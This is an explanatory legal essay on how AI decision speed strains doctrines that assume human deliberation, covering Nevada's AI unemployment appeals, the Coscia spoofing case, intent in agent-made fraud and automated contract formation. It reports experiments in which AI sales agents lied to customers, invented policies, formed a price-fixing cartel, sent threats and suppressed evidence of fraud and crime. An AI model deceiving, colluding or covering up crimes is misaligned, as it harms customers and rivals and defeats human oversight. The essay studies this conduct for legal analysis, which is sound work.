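# Legal doctrines that assume a moment of human deliberation, and how the speed of AI strains them

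## Why law looks for a moment of decision, and what AI does to it

Many legal rules assume that a particular person considered a matter and decided it at a time that could later be identified. Criminal courts ask what a defendant intended at the time of the act. A contract requires agreement between the parties, and a surgeon needs the patient's consent to operate. Judges reviewing a government department's decision look at what the responsible official considered. Lawyers have no single name for this identifiable time, so we call it the *deliberative moment*. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft rulings, make offers and refuse claims faster than a person can think about any one of them, which was not possible when most of these rules were made.

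Unemployment appeals in Nevada show this difficulty in ordinary administration. When a person who loses a claim for benefits appeals, a state employee called an appeals referee holds a hearing and issues a written decision. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a tool run by Google reviews the hearing record and documents, checks them against Nevada law and produces a ruling, which the referee must approve. The state has since put the tool into use and claimants cannot opt out, according to an opinion column, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*.

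A state official quoted in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) estimated two minutes for the AI's share of the work and three to five for the referee's check. By 2026 the agency's estimate for the check had grown to 10 to 30 minutes, which is enough time for a careful referee to do a meaningful review. But some appeals took only ten minutes before the tool arrived, so a full review can eliminate the time saved, and the obvious way to recover it is to review less. In lawsuits over American health insurance, plaintiffs allege that an insurer's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied.

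If a referee signs a refusal after a glance, it is hard to say when anyone decided it. The moment could be the signature. It could be during testing, when state workers ran old appeals through the tool and judged whether it reached the right result. The contract required the tool to be right, in their judgment, nine times out of ten. Or the moment could be August 2024, when state officials approved that contract. It is just as hard to say whose decision it was, because the referee heard the evidence and signed, but the written reasoning came from a system that Google runs and the agency tested.

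Nevada still has a serious case for the tool. In a submission published by NASCIO (2025), the association of US states' chief information officers, the state pointed out that delay leaves people without money for basic needs. It also argued that the tool would help apply the law more consistently and free referees to work on the harder legal questions.

### Four jobs of the deliberative moment

Courts look to the moment of deliberation to decide whether someone is to blame. For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of perjury, which requires that the witness knew the statement was false or believed it untrue. Fraud claims and many regulatory claims require a similar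 state of mind, which American lawyers call scienter.

A decision can also give permission. Agreement turns taking someone's goods into buying them, so contract law has to identify a party who agreed. Informed consent makes surgery lawful, and it requires a patient who had the relevant information and chose to go ahead. Data-protection law treats consent as one of several grounds on which a firm may process personal data, but the Law Commission doubts that anyone can give informed consent to a use of their data that the firm itself cannot explain.

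Courts also often defer to a decision that the right person thought through, even if the judges would have chosen differently. The business judgment rule protects American company directors in this way by presuming that they decided on an informed basis and in good faith. Federal agencies have to do more to get deference, because under arbitrary-and-capricious review a court sets aside an agency's rule or mass decision if the agency gave no reasoned explanation.

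Finally, a moment of decision allows courts to hold officials accountable. An official who decides an individual's case must consider the relevant factors and ignore the rest. In the Law Commission's example of a spouse's visa, the couple's relationship is relevant and the applicant's hair colour is not, and a court can ask the official which factors went into the decision. When software recommends a decision and a person confirms it, the lawfulness of the result may depend on whether there was meaningful human involvement or the person rubber-stamped the recommendation without considering it. A claimant who suspects that nobody looked at the case has to prove it, usually from records held by the other side.

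Law reformers have noticed the problem of accountability in particular. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) says that public law developed around "the accountability of human officials and not automated systems", and describes a legal framework for automated decisions as arguably the most significant current challenge in the field. It adds that whether a public body may lawfully use such a system to carry out a given statutory function is still an open question. The Public Law Project's register listed 55 algorithmic tools in British administrative decision-making in 2025, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. New Zealand has no overarching law on the subject either, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), which announced a review.

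Many official acts need no deliberation. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to an Australian Senate committee, gives the hypothetical example of a benefit that goes to anyone listed as a citizen in a certain database. A clerk or a program could look up the name and get the same answer. The bill discussed in the submission goes much further. It would let the head of Australia's disability insurance scheme arrange for computer programs to take actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues know of no Australian precedent for such express permission. The drafters presumably included it because they feared a court might otherwise strike down a decision that no person had considered.

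### Compression, distribution and displacement

*Compression* means that the time for human consideration shrinks to seconds or less. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as buying or filing, without a person approving each one. The Law Commission imagines one that books a holiday by negotiating the room and the price with the hotel's own AI agent. The two systems could finish negotiating before the traveller had read the first offer.

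*Distribution* means that several people and systems each make part of a decision. The Law Commission's example is a diagnostic tool. One company trains a general model, another adapts it to medical images, a specialist firm prepares the data, a software company builds a program around the model, and a clinician uses the result to treat a patient. If the diagnosis is wrong, each of them can blame someone else's part of the work.

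*Displacement* moves the human choice back to when someone designs, configures or deploys the system. Since July 2024 the Australian government has used an assessment tool to set funding packages for older people's care, and human assessors must accept its result. Brennan and colleagues count 834 requests for review by March 2026. An assessor still meets the applicant, but the people who decided how the tool works made the choices that matter before the applicant turned up. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 on similar plans for the disability scheme, under which a program would generate support plans that staff could not amend.

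Compression is partly a policy choice. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) that the speed of judges, lawyers and clients limits how far AI can accelerate legal work unless institutions give up some human involvement. They expect judges who face many more machine-written filings either to take longer or to delegate more to assistants. An institution that refuses to compress its decisions may therefore end up distributing them through delegation.

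People often confuse these changes with opacity, the difficulty of explaining how a system reached its output, and with plain error. The American case of *State v Loomis*, which the Law Commission discusses, was about opacity rather than speed. A Wisconsin court had sentenced a man partly on the basis of a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending and whose method was a trade secret. He argued that the law entitled him to an individualised sentence based on accurate information. The state's supreme court rejected the challenge, in part because the score had not been the only factor.

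Errors can occur in decisions that require little deliberation. Australian auditors, whose findings Brennan and colleagues cite, estimated that a government system for calculating pension rates underpaid people by A$1.33 billion over three years and overpaid others by A$3.67 billion. Those people needed correct arithmetic, and having an official deliberate over each payment would have been a poor way to get it. Conversely, a tool could be transparent and always right without anyone having considered the case. Better explanations and testing are worth having, but they do not give a referee time to consider a case.

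### Subjective and objective tests

AI strains some legal tests far more than others. Under a subjective test, a court asks what the actual person knew, believed or intended. Under an objective test, it asks what a reasonable person would have done or understood in the same position.

The Law Commission gives an example of each. In the United Kingdom it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in order to draw someone into certain financial agreements. A company might hand all its messages to investors over to an AI system, which adapts to send false statements because they win more investors. If no employee checks the messages before they go out, it is hard to say that the company knew of any false statement. Recklessness combines a subjective test, whether the company was aware of a risk, with an objective one, whether it was unreasonable to take that risk. If the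 company honestly foresaw nothing of the kind, or thought it very unlikely after careful testing, the prosecution may fail on recklessness as well. In that case nobody would have committed a crime, even though false statements led the investors to sign.

If a household robot injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons no one can discover, the claim is in negligence. A court asks whether a reasonable maker would have foreseen that sort of harm and guarded against it. Even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. The maker may still win by proving that it took every reasonable precaution. Either way, the court can examine the design and testing without having to establish what anyone was thinking when the injury happened.

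The difference arises because a subjective test requires a fact about a mind at a particular time, and there may be no such fact when software acts alone. An objective test compares conduct with a standard, and that conduct may have occurred months earlier. This test is also difficult, because somebody has to set the standard. The Law Commission asks what a reasonable doctor does when disagreeing with a system that reads scans better than doctors do, and whether a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has breached a duty. These questions are hard, but courts regularly answer questions of this kind.

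### Fictions older than AI

Law relied on fictions about deliberation long before computers. A company has no mind, so to convict one of a crime that requires knowledge or intent, courts generally attribute to it the state of mind of a suitable human being. In English law, a signed contract usually binds someone who didn't read it, provided nobody misled them, and a civil servant's decision can count as the minister's own. Commerce and government would be hard to run without these fictions.

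Each of these fictions still relies on a person, however. Someone in the company knew, someone signed the document, or a civil servant opened the file on the minister's behalf. In the investor example, no employee has knowledge that a court could attribute to the company, so the fiction cannot apply. Australia's parliament has dealt with the gap by statute, one Act at a time. Brennan and colleagues report that by 2024, 46 provisions in various Acts allowed a computer to make administrative decisions, often with no safeguards. Provisions like these give a decision legal authority, but there is still no official who remembers making it.

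### Does deliberation matter in itself?

How much the loss of human deliberation matters depends on why deliberation is valuable. If it is valuable only as a sign that a decision is probably good, a machine with a better record than people should be welcome. But deliberation may be part of what makes a decision lawful or fair at all.

*Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026), an essay in the online edition of the New York University Law Review, collects the arguments for the view that deliberation matters in itself. Avery calls bias, secrecy and inaccuracy "easy" problems because people can at least imagine what solving them would involve. The hard problem is whether a machine's rulings would still have the authority of law if it reasoned perfectly. Avery pictures a woman contesting a fine in a small-claims court, where an AI system applies the rules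 to her statement without a mistake. She had also been promised a person who would listen, explain what became of her arguments and take responsibility for the answer. Avery also draws on the legal scholar Joshua Davis, who argues that moral judgment requires a first-person point of view. On this argument, a machine cannot hold reasons as its own and take blame for them the way a judge can.

Volokh (2019) had defended the opposite position seven years earlier in *Chief Justice Robots*. Volokh argues that a program is qualified to be a judge if it regularly writes more persuasive opinions than human judges and its makers can protect it from hacking, whether or not its rulings involve any human judgment. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), Volokh said it becomes hard to justify preferring judges who demonstrably produce worse work. Ian Kerr, a law professor at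 the University of Ottawa, answered in the same article that how a decision is made matters as much as the outcome. Volokh's point is strong for anyone who has lost a case because a human judge was careless.

Avery also has experimental evidence. Participants read a court ruling about the use of a public park. Some were told that the court had worked unaided, others that it had used AI for research, and others that AI had done the research and drafting and the court had only approved the result. The text of the ruling was the same for everyone. Participants gave the ruling less moral authority when AI had written it, and thought it less able to shape moral beliefs. Even AI research alone lowered their ratings somewhat. Experiments with legislation gave similar results. Avery concedes that such studies are few and rest mostly on surveys with modest samples. They are also weak evidence that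 people care about more than results, because a participant may rate the ruling lower because she suspects that the machine missed something.

Legal positivists, who hold that a rule is law because the right body adopted it in the right way, object more simply that a ruling a court duly issues is valid no matter who drafted it. Avery replies that this settles validity but not whether the people under the law will see it as legitimate. That is fair, but the parties are usually fighting over validity, as in Nevada, where the claimant needs to know whether the refusal stands.

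The better answer probably differs from one job to the next. For deference, deliberation seems to matter mostly as a sign of quality, so good evidence of accuracy might replace it. Permission requires an actual choice, and neither a high success rate nor the fact that a patient would have agreed to an operation can replace that choice. Blame is closer to permission than to deference, because for many crimes the offender's state of mind is a large part of what the law punishes. Answerability falls somewhere between, since most people appealing a refusal of benefits want the right result above all, but they also want someone to have to explain any mistake.

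### Three questions and three verdicts

Each doctrine raises the questions of when the decision was made, who made it, and what would prove it. In Nevada, the decision is most naturally dated to the referee's approval, which also makes it the referee's decision. Proof is harder because a signature shows that the referee approved the draft but is little evidence that the referee considered it. The time spent on the file, the changes made to the text, and the share of drafts that referees reject would all be better evidence, if the agency keeps those records.

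A doctrine *holds* if it works unchanged, as when a shopkeeper has an AI system draft a supply contract, reads it and signs it, and so agrees to it in the ordinary way. A doctrine *strains* if it works only through a fiction or a new duty, as when a court treats the referee's glance as a considered decision, or a legislature requires the referee to do more than glance. It *fails* if it gives no answer or a perverse one. The investor example comes close to failure because, under the test of knowledge, a company risks conviction if its staff read the outgoing messages but has a defence if they read nothing. Recklessness may close that gap, but only if the prosecutor can show that someone at the company saw the risk.

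## Proving intent or knowledge when software did the act

To convict someone of fraud, a prosecutor must identify the state of mind the offence requires and prove that a particular person had it at the time of the wrongful act. Lawyers call this timing rule concurrence. A driver who accidentally kills a neighbour and is glad the next morning has not committed murder, because the wish came after the death. A customer who sues for fraud must prove much the same things, but to a lower standard.

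Suppose a shop that sells refurbished laptops hands its sales over to an AI agent and tells it only to maximise profit. When a customer asks about a battery, the agent says it is new, although the stock records list it as four years old, and the customer pays extra. Courts treat software as property, so the agent cannot stand trial, and the prosecutor has to look for a guilty state of mind in the owner.

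### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The Model Penal Code, a template many American states have borrowed from, ranks four states of mind by how blameworthy they are. People act with *purpose* if they consciously want the result. The laptop owner would have purpose if they chose the agent hoping it would lie about batteries. *Knowledge* means being aware of what one is doing, or practically certain of what it will cause. An owner who reads the agent's chats on Monday, sees the lie and leaves the agent running has knowledge when it repeats the lie on Tuesday.

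*Recklessness* means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An owner is reckless if they read the supplier's warning that the agent sometimes invents product details and decided not to pay to have its claims checked against the stock records. *Negligence* means the owner never thought about the risk but a reasonable shopkeeper would have. This is probably the most common case, since most people who buy a sales agent are thinking about sales rather than the agent's errors.

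Negligence is rarely enough for a serious crime. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that most ordinary American offences require the defendant to have acted knowingly, and some require acting willfully, which means knowing the conduct was unlawful. Criminal fraud also requires intent to defraud. But a customer's civil claim for deceit usually succeeds if the seller was reckless about the truth, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against a deceptive sales practice without proving any intent.

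The requirement of concurrence can still be met when the human choice came before the software's act, provided the person already intended the result when making that choice. Someone who plants a time bomb is guilty of murder even if asleep when it goes off, because the planting is the act and the intention existed at that time. The same reasoning applies if an agent wrote its message at three in the morning while its owner slept.

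### United States v. Coscia

Michael Coscia traded commodity futures, contracts to buy or sell goods such as copper at a fixed price on a later date. For about ten weeks from August 2011, he used two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, that worked far faster than a person could follow. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017), he became the first trader convicted under the federal ban on spoofing. The statute defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Almost any trader may cancel an order, so whether an order is spoofing depends on what the trader intends when placing it.

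*USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), an opinion of the federal appeals court in Chicago, describes one round of trading in copper. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755 on the exchange's price scale, slightly above the market. His program then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand appear to be rising, and the five contracts sold at his price. To buy them back more cheaply, the program placed a small buy order at 32750 and large sell orders, for 184 contracts in all, at 32770 and then 32765, which made it look as if there was a glut. The small order went through and the program cancelled the large ones. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. The program repeated it tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders, and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

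Nobody could have considered 450,000 orders one at a time, so the prosecutors proved intent from the design of the program. Its designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. Park had set the large orders to cancel after a certain time, usually milliseconds, when any of them was partly filled, or when the small order was complete. When the regulator's lawyers asked why the small orders had no such settings, Coscia replied that this was "just how it was programmed". According to Law360 (2017), Judge Ripple treated Park's testimony as critical at the appeal hearing, and lawyers told the publication that the word "decoy" had probably made the case easy for jurors to understand.

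The trading records supported Park. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders were filled but only 0.08% of the large ones. Just 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. Coscia's lawyers objected that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The court answered that an ordinary trader means an order to go through if certain conditions arise, such as an order to sell once the price reaches a given level. Coscia never wanted the large orders to go through. The court upheld the convictions and the 36-month prison sentence.

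On timing, Ripple wrote that Coscia had placed the orders with "the present intent to always cancel the large orders". Coscia was presumably not thinking about any particular order at the instant the program sent it. The court rightly saw no difficulty in this, because the program was carrying out a standing plan as Coscia had designed it. The rule of concurrence is therefore satisfied without a legal fiction. Automation even helped the prosecution, because it left behind a specification and a programmer who could describe it to a jury, evidence that manual trading would not have produced. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the same court confirmed that spoofing is a form of fraud in *United States v. Smith*, an August 2025 decision about three former JPMorgan traders.

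### When nobody asked for the deception

The laptop case has no equivalent of Park. The owner's only instruction was to maximise profit, a lawful instruction that many honest businesses might give. The prosecutor could still collect statistics like those in *Coscia*, perhaps showing that the agent misdescribes old batteries far more often than new ones. But these would show only how the software behaved, whereas the figures in *Coscia* confirmed what a person had ordered.

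Experiments suggest that the example is realistic. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes how Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings, to have 20 commercial models each run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agents had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints. The researchers told them to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor forbade misconduct. Some agents refused refunds by calling a defect normal variation or citing nonexistent company policies. When four agents competed in one market, three formed a price-fixing cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?* (Nair, 2026) credits what appears to be the same research to New York University's compliance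 programme.

The fee for processing text also led the agents to deliberate less. According to the Harvard Gazette, their reasoning logs showed that they weighed refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review, to save money.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails that competing agents sent each other in 20 runs of the multi-agent version of the simulation, with 13 different models. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that the email contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Misaligned emails appeared in every run, and about 65% of them contained false factual claims, as also happened in the laptop shop, although these emails went to rival businesses rather than customers.

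Soltes told the Gazette that the misconduct in the Harvard study "was not an accident" and that the logs can sometimes read like mens rea. But Li and colleagues had reasoning logs for 218 of the misaligned emails, and only 33 of those logs clearly confirmed a wrongful intention, mostly in cases of collusion. For false factual claims, their main classifier, an AI model, found no confirmed intention in 131 logs, while two other models found four and five cases. These counts are minimums because the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning. Another 69 emails looked innocent but had logs that showed knowing misrepresentation.

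False claims about payments are the hardest to excuse. The agents could have checked all 137 in their own bank records, and in 73% of cases the agent had read those records within the previous simulated day. A human clerk who did the same would look either dishonest or very careless, but the researchers could not tell which description fitted the agents. Even a court willing to look for a guilty mind in the software would therefore often find nothing conclusive.

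Peterson and Nolette, in an article on the legal site Mondaq, warn that prosecutors may lose such cases. In one hypothetical, a struggling hospital has an AI agent bill the government and tells it to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months the agent starts using billing codes that inflate the payments. In the other, a small trading firm trains its agent on federal statutes published before Congress expressly banned spoofing in 2010. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale. The trades could be identical to Coscia's, but nobody asked for decoy orders. Peterson and Nolette conclude that no person at either organisation acted knowingly or willfully, and that the most anyone could prove is negligence.

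They are probably right about the first weeks. After that, the hospital's finance staff would see receipts rise, and a manager who found out why and left the agent running would know about every false bill from then on. Prosecutors in such cases will do better to look for the date of the first complaint or odd figure than to argue about the day of deployment.

American enforcement policy has so far concentrated on people who decide to commit a crime and then use AI to do it. An executive order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting the misuse of AI, and Nair points out that the order treats agents as tools that people use. In November the Justice Department announced a task force on AI-related enforcement. Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* lists its targets as foreign states, transnational criminal organisations,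 and people or companies engaged in fraud, which would include Coscia but not the laptop owner.

### Older ways to reach the person behind the act

Criminal law has long had rules for defendants who act through others. If a smuggler hides drugs in an unsuspecting traveller's suitcase, courts treat the smuggler as having carried them, because the traveller was an innocent agent. Software fits the traveller's role well. But the rule only attributes the act to the smuggler, who must still have known about the drugs. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how an incomplete instruction could lead an AI agent to scrape private company data and trade on it, which is insider dealing. Neither the user who gave that instruction nor the laptop owner had the kind of knowledge the smuggler had.

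Wilful blindness is a closer fit. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An owner who suspects the agent of lying and turns off the chat logs would meet that test, but it would not cover an owner who never considered whether the agent might be lying.

Some evidence suggests that people use vague instructions for this purpose. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, who were more likely to cheat when they could have an AI system do it for them. The effect was especially strong when they could give the system a broad goal without telling it to be dishonest. A jury that learned of this research might examine an instruction like "maximise profit" more closely, but it could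 hardly convict on those words alone, because honest owners use them too.

Just Security compares several past cases about dangerous products and animals that show how much warning prosecutors need to prove recklessness. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and chose to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. In California, Marjorie Knoller had seen or heard of about 30 incidents in which her two dogs were out of control or threatening before they killed a neighbour. The state's supreme court held that she could be guilty of murder only if she was aware that she was endangering someone's life. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming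 device.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, cite the Uber case as a sign that blame may fall on the nearest human regardless of how much control they had. The example is weak because the driver's job was to watch the road. The danger is more serious for a sales assistant whose company names them as the agent's supervisor when they have no time to read its messages.

Published tests are making it harder to plead ignorance of how AI agents behave. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that a newer model had set a record in the vending simulation while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulated an economy in which AI agents run coffee businesses, and gave two roasters a revenue target. When the same model, GPT-6 Astra, ran both, the firms sold each other coffee at about 60 times the market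 price so that each could record $30,000 in revenue. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second roaster under the same target, it refused every such trade. A buyer could have compared the two models before choosing one, which is relevant to negligence. Recklessness is harder to prove, because the owner of a small shop may never have heard of these tests.

Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, a company can also know something that none of its employees knows in full. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew about the rules for reporting cash transactions. If one employee at the laptop shop knows that the batteries are old and another knows that the agent calls them new, a court could say that the shop knew its statements were false. But fraud also requires intent, and Peterson and Nolette cite a later appeals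 court's view that a company's intent depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. The doctrine also wouldn't help if the battery's age and the agent's messages existed only in databases that no employee had read, because there would be no employee knowledge to combine.

The customer might prefer to blame the AI company that built the agent, but that is even harder, because a person who helps with a crime must generally have meant it to succeed. Just Security contrasts two prosecutions. Juries convicted several managers of the website Backpage, who edited prostitution advertisements to hide what they offered and coached advertisers on the wording. FedEx kept shipping for online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial. The maker of a general-purpose sales agent looks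 much more like FedEx.

### Proposals for filling the gap

Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI programs create risks without having intentions in the human sense. Instead of looking for intent in the software, they would hold the people who design, deploy and use it to objective standards. A court could ask whether these people took reasonable care, or presume that they intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Ayres and Balkin answer the worry that this removes an important protection by arguing that intent requirements exist partly to protect human freedom, which a program does not have. For instance, American public figures who sue for libel must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This rule keeps the fear of a lawsuit from silencing public debate,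 but a program does not fear being sued.

This works well for civil claims. The laptop customer would only have to show that a careful seller would have checked the agent's statements against its stock records. But in criminal law the defendant is a person who can lose their freedom. The presumption about foreseeable consequences would also conflict with *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), in which the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his acts. An American legislature that wanted to use objective standards in criminal cases would have to write offences that do not require intent.

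Gervais and Nay take nearly the opposite approach in *The Phantom Agent*. They argue that legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility, not a report on someone's inner life, and that courts already infer it from conduct or attribute it to companies. Judges could therefore use a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, then attribute that conduct to an identifiable human principal. The software would gain no rights or legal personality. To support the idea, they ran experiments on whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal through repeated failures and whether they develop negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Nay founded Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for legal and compliance work, so he has a commercial interest in how courts treat them.

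Gervais and Nay's account describes contract law accurately, since a person who seems to agree is usually bound. In criminal law, however, it confuses inferring a person's actual intent with attributing intent to them, which judges treat as separate. The jury in *Coscia* inferred Coscia's actual intent from fill rates and program settings, and the defence was free to prove that inference wrong. If a court treated the laptop agent's lie as intentional and attributed that intention to the owner, it would assign the owner a state of mind that nobody had. That might be an acceptable basis for fining the company, since corporate guilt already rests on attribution, but it would be a poor reason to imprison the owner. For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay themselves favour a targeted use of recklessness and of offences that punish endangering others.

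Mukherjee and Chang propose a method for gathering evidence, which they call Operational Agency. A court would examine the AI system's goals as a proxy for intent, its capacity to predict results as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then map how the developer, the firms that adapted or deployed the system, and the users each contributed to the harm. In one example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user did not ask for copying, and none of the agents can be sued. The map is supposed to show whose choices made the copying likely.

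In the laptop shop example, evidence about safety design is useful. If the agent had access to the stock records and nobody required it to check them, that is good evidence of how much care the owner took. Evidence about the agent's predictions is easier to misread. If the logs show that the agent predicted the customer would pay more for a battery described as new, that is evidence of what the owner foresaw only if the owner read the logs or had some other reason to expect the same. The method therefore seems best suited to proving negligence, or recklessness where there were warnings. Mukherjee and Chang also intend it to help defendants, and a firm with careful safeguards should welcome a court's examination of them.

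### Failure-to-prevent offences and California's AB 316

Legislators have begun to reduce what a prosecutor or plaintiff must prove. Under the United Kingdom's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation is guilty of an offence if an associated person commits a listed fraud intending to benefit the organisation. Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the organisation. As WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) explains, the prosecution need not show that anyone senior knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

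The Act does not require a guilty mind among the company's senior managers, but someone associated with the company must still have one. If a national laptop chain's agent falsely says that a laptop has a new battery and no employee knows, no associated person has committed fraud, because software is not a person. The offence therefore fails where the company has automated most thoroughly. But under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by dishonestly making a statement while knowing that it might be untrue or misleading, so a sales manager who suspects the agent and keeps it running to meet a target risks liability for himself and the chain. Parliament could close the gap by extending the offence to false statements that a company's software makes for its benefit, while keeping the defence of reasonable procedures.

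In civil cases, California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The laptop owner could no longer answer the customer's lawsuit by saying that the agent came up with the lie on its own. But the statute still allows other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability, and it does not remove the need to prove any state of mind the claim requires. A customer who sues for deceit must still show that the owner knew of the falsehood or was reckless about it. A customer who sues for negligence gains more, because the owner loses the easiest excuse and must address what precautions the shop took.

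### Punishing people who have no guilty mind

One objection to most of these reforms is that they punish blameless people. The laptop owner may have bought a well-reviewed product, given it an ordinary instruction and had no reason to expect a lie. A fraud conviction would label that owner a cheat. Peterson and Nolette add that American courts have held that due process generally requires proof of some personal blame before people can be imprisoned for acts they neither committed, directed, aided nor knew about.

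One reply is that negligence is a kind of blame. A court can judge someone's decision to put an untested agent in front of customers as of the time they made it. Peterson and Nolette suggest that legislatures could lower the mental state for some crimes to negligence or gross negligence. They also cite American food and drug law, under which corporate officers can be guilty of a misdemeanour without any guilty state of mind. This reply is sound as long as the offence's name and penalty fit the fault. Failing to supervise a sales agent is a real fault, but it is different from setting out to deceive customers, and less serious.

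Another reply is that leaving the gap open rewards companies whose staff read nothing, as in the Law Commission's investor example. In *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026), researchers told AI agents to maximise a company's profit, and in most instances the agents suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect it. A company with such an agent could also lose the records that might have given its managers guilty knowledge, without any manager deciding to destroy them. This is a good argument for penalising companies, but a much weaker one for convicting individuals, who would be punished for an incentive that the law had created.

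Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the most straightforward answer may be to hold responsible the managers who oversee an agent, on the assumption that they monitor it. But Soltes also recognized that much of the promised efficiency disappears if a person has to approve every step. A duty to take reasonable precautions requires less. A laptop chain could meet it by having software compare the agent's product claims with the stock records, reading a sample of the chats each week, and switching the agent off when customers complain about batteries.

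## Deciding who is bound when software makes a contract

Contract law depends much less on what people were thinking than criminal law does. Suppose a homeowner tells her AI agent to buy enough green paint for her hallway. She needs four tins at $50 each, but the agent mistakes the hallway's 40 square metres for the number of tins and orders 40 from a paint shop, for $2,000. The shop's server confirms the order within a second, before anyone on either side has read it. The shop still needs to know whether the order is binding before it starts mixing paint.

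A contract normally needs an *offer*, in which one party proposes terms it is ready to be bound by, and an *acceptance* of those terms by the other. Lawyers sometimes call this a meeting of minds, but common-law courts mostly follow the *objective theory* of agreement, asking what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood. A shop could reasonably take an order for 40 tins as a wish to buy 40 tins, since a decorator might well send one. If the homeowner had typed the wrong number herself, she would normally have to pay, unless the shop knew of her mistake. The theory protects people who act on what others appear to agree to.

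A contract can therefore be binding even if no human mind was involved at the moment it was made. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the main ruling on contracts between programs, the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on two English cases. In the first, a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the driver accepts by putting money in. In the second, from 2007, insurers let brokers use a program that priced risks and issued policies. The English court held that the insurers were bound by policies they did not yet know about, because they had set the program's criteria and invited brokers to use it.

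Nearly every American state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did or the terms they reached. A program and a person can also form one. The drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions, but in their official comment they anticipated software that learns from experience and left courts free to apply the act to it.

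In 2024, the United Nations' trade-law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to copy into their own statutes (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 5, nobody can challenge a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes what a system does to whoever the parties have agreed on or, failing that, to the person who uses the system to do it. An unexpected outcome does not change the attribution. According to the official guide, the drafters avoided the word "decision" in article 5 because it might imply that the software had a will of its own.

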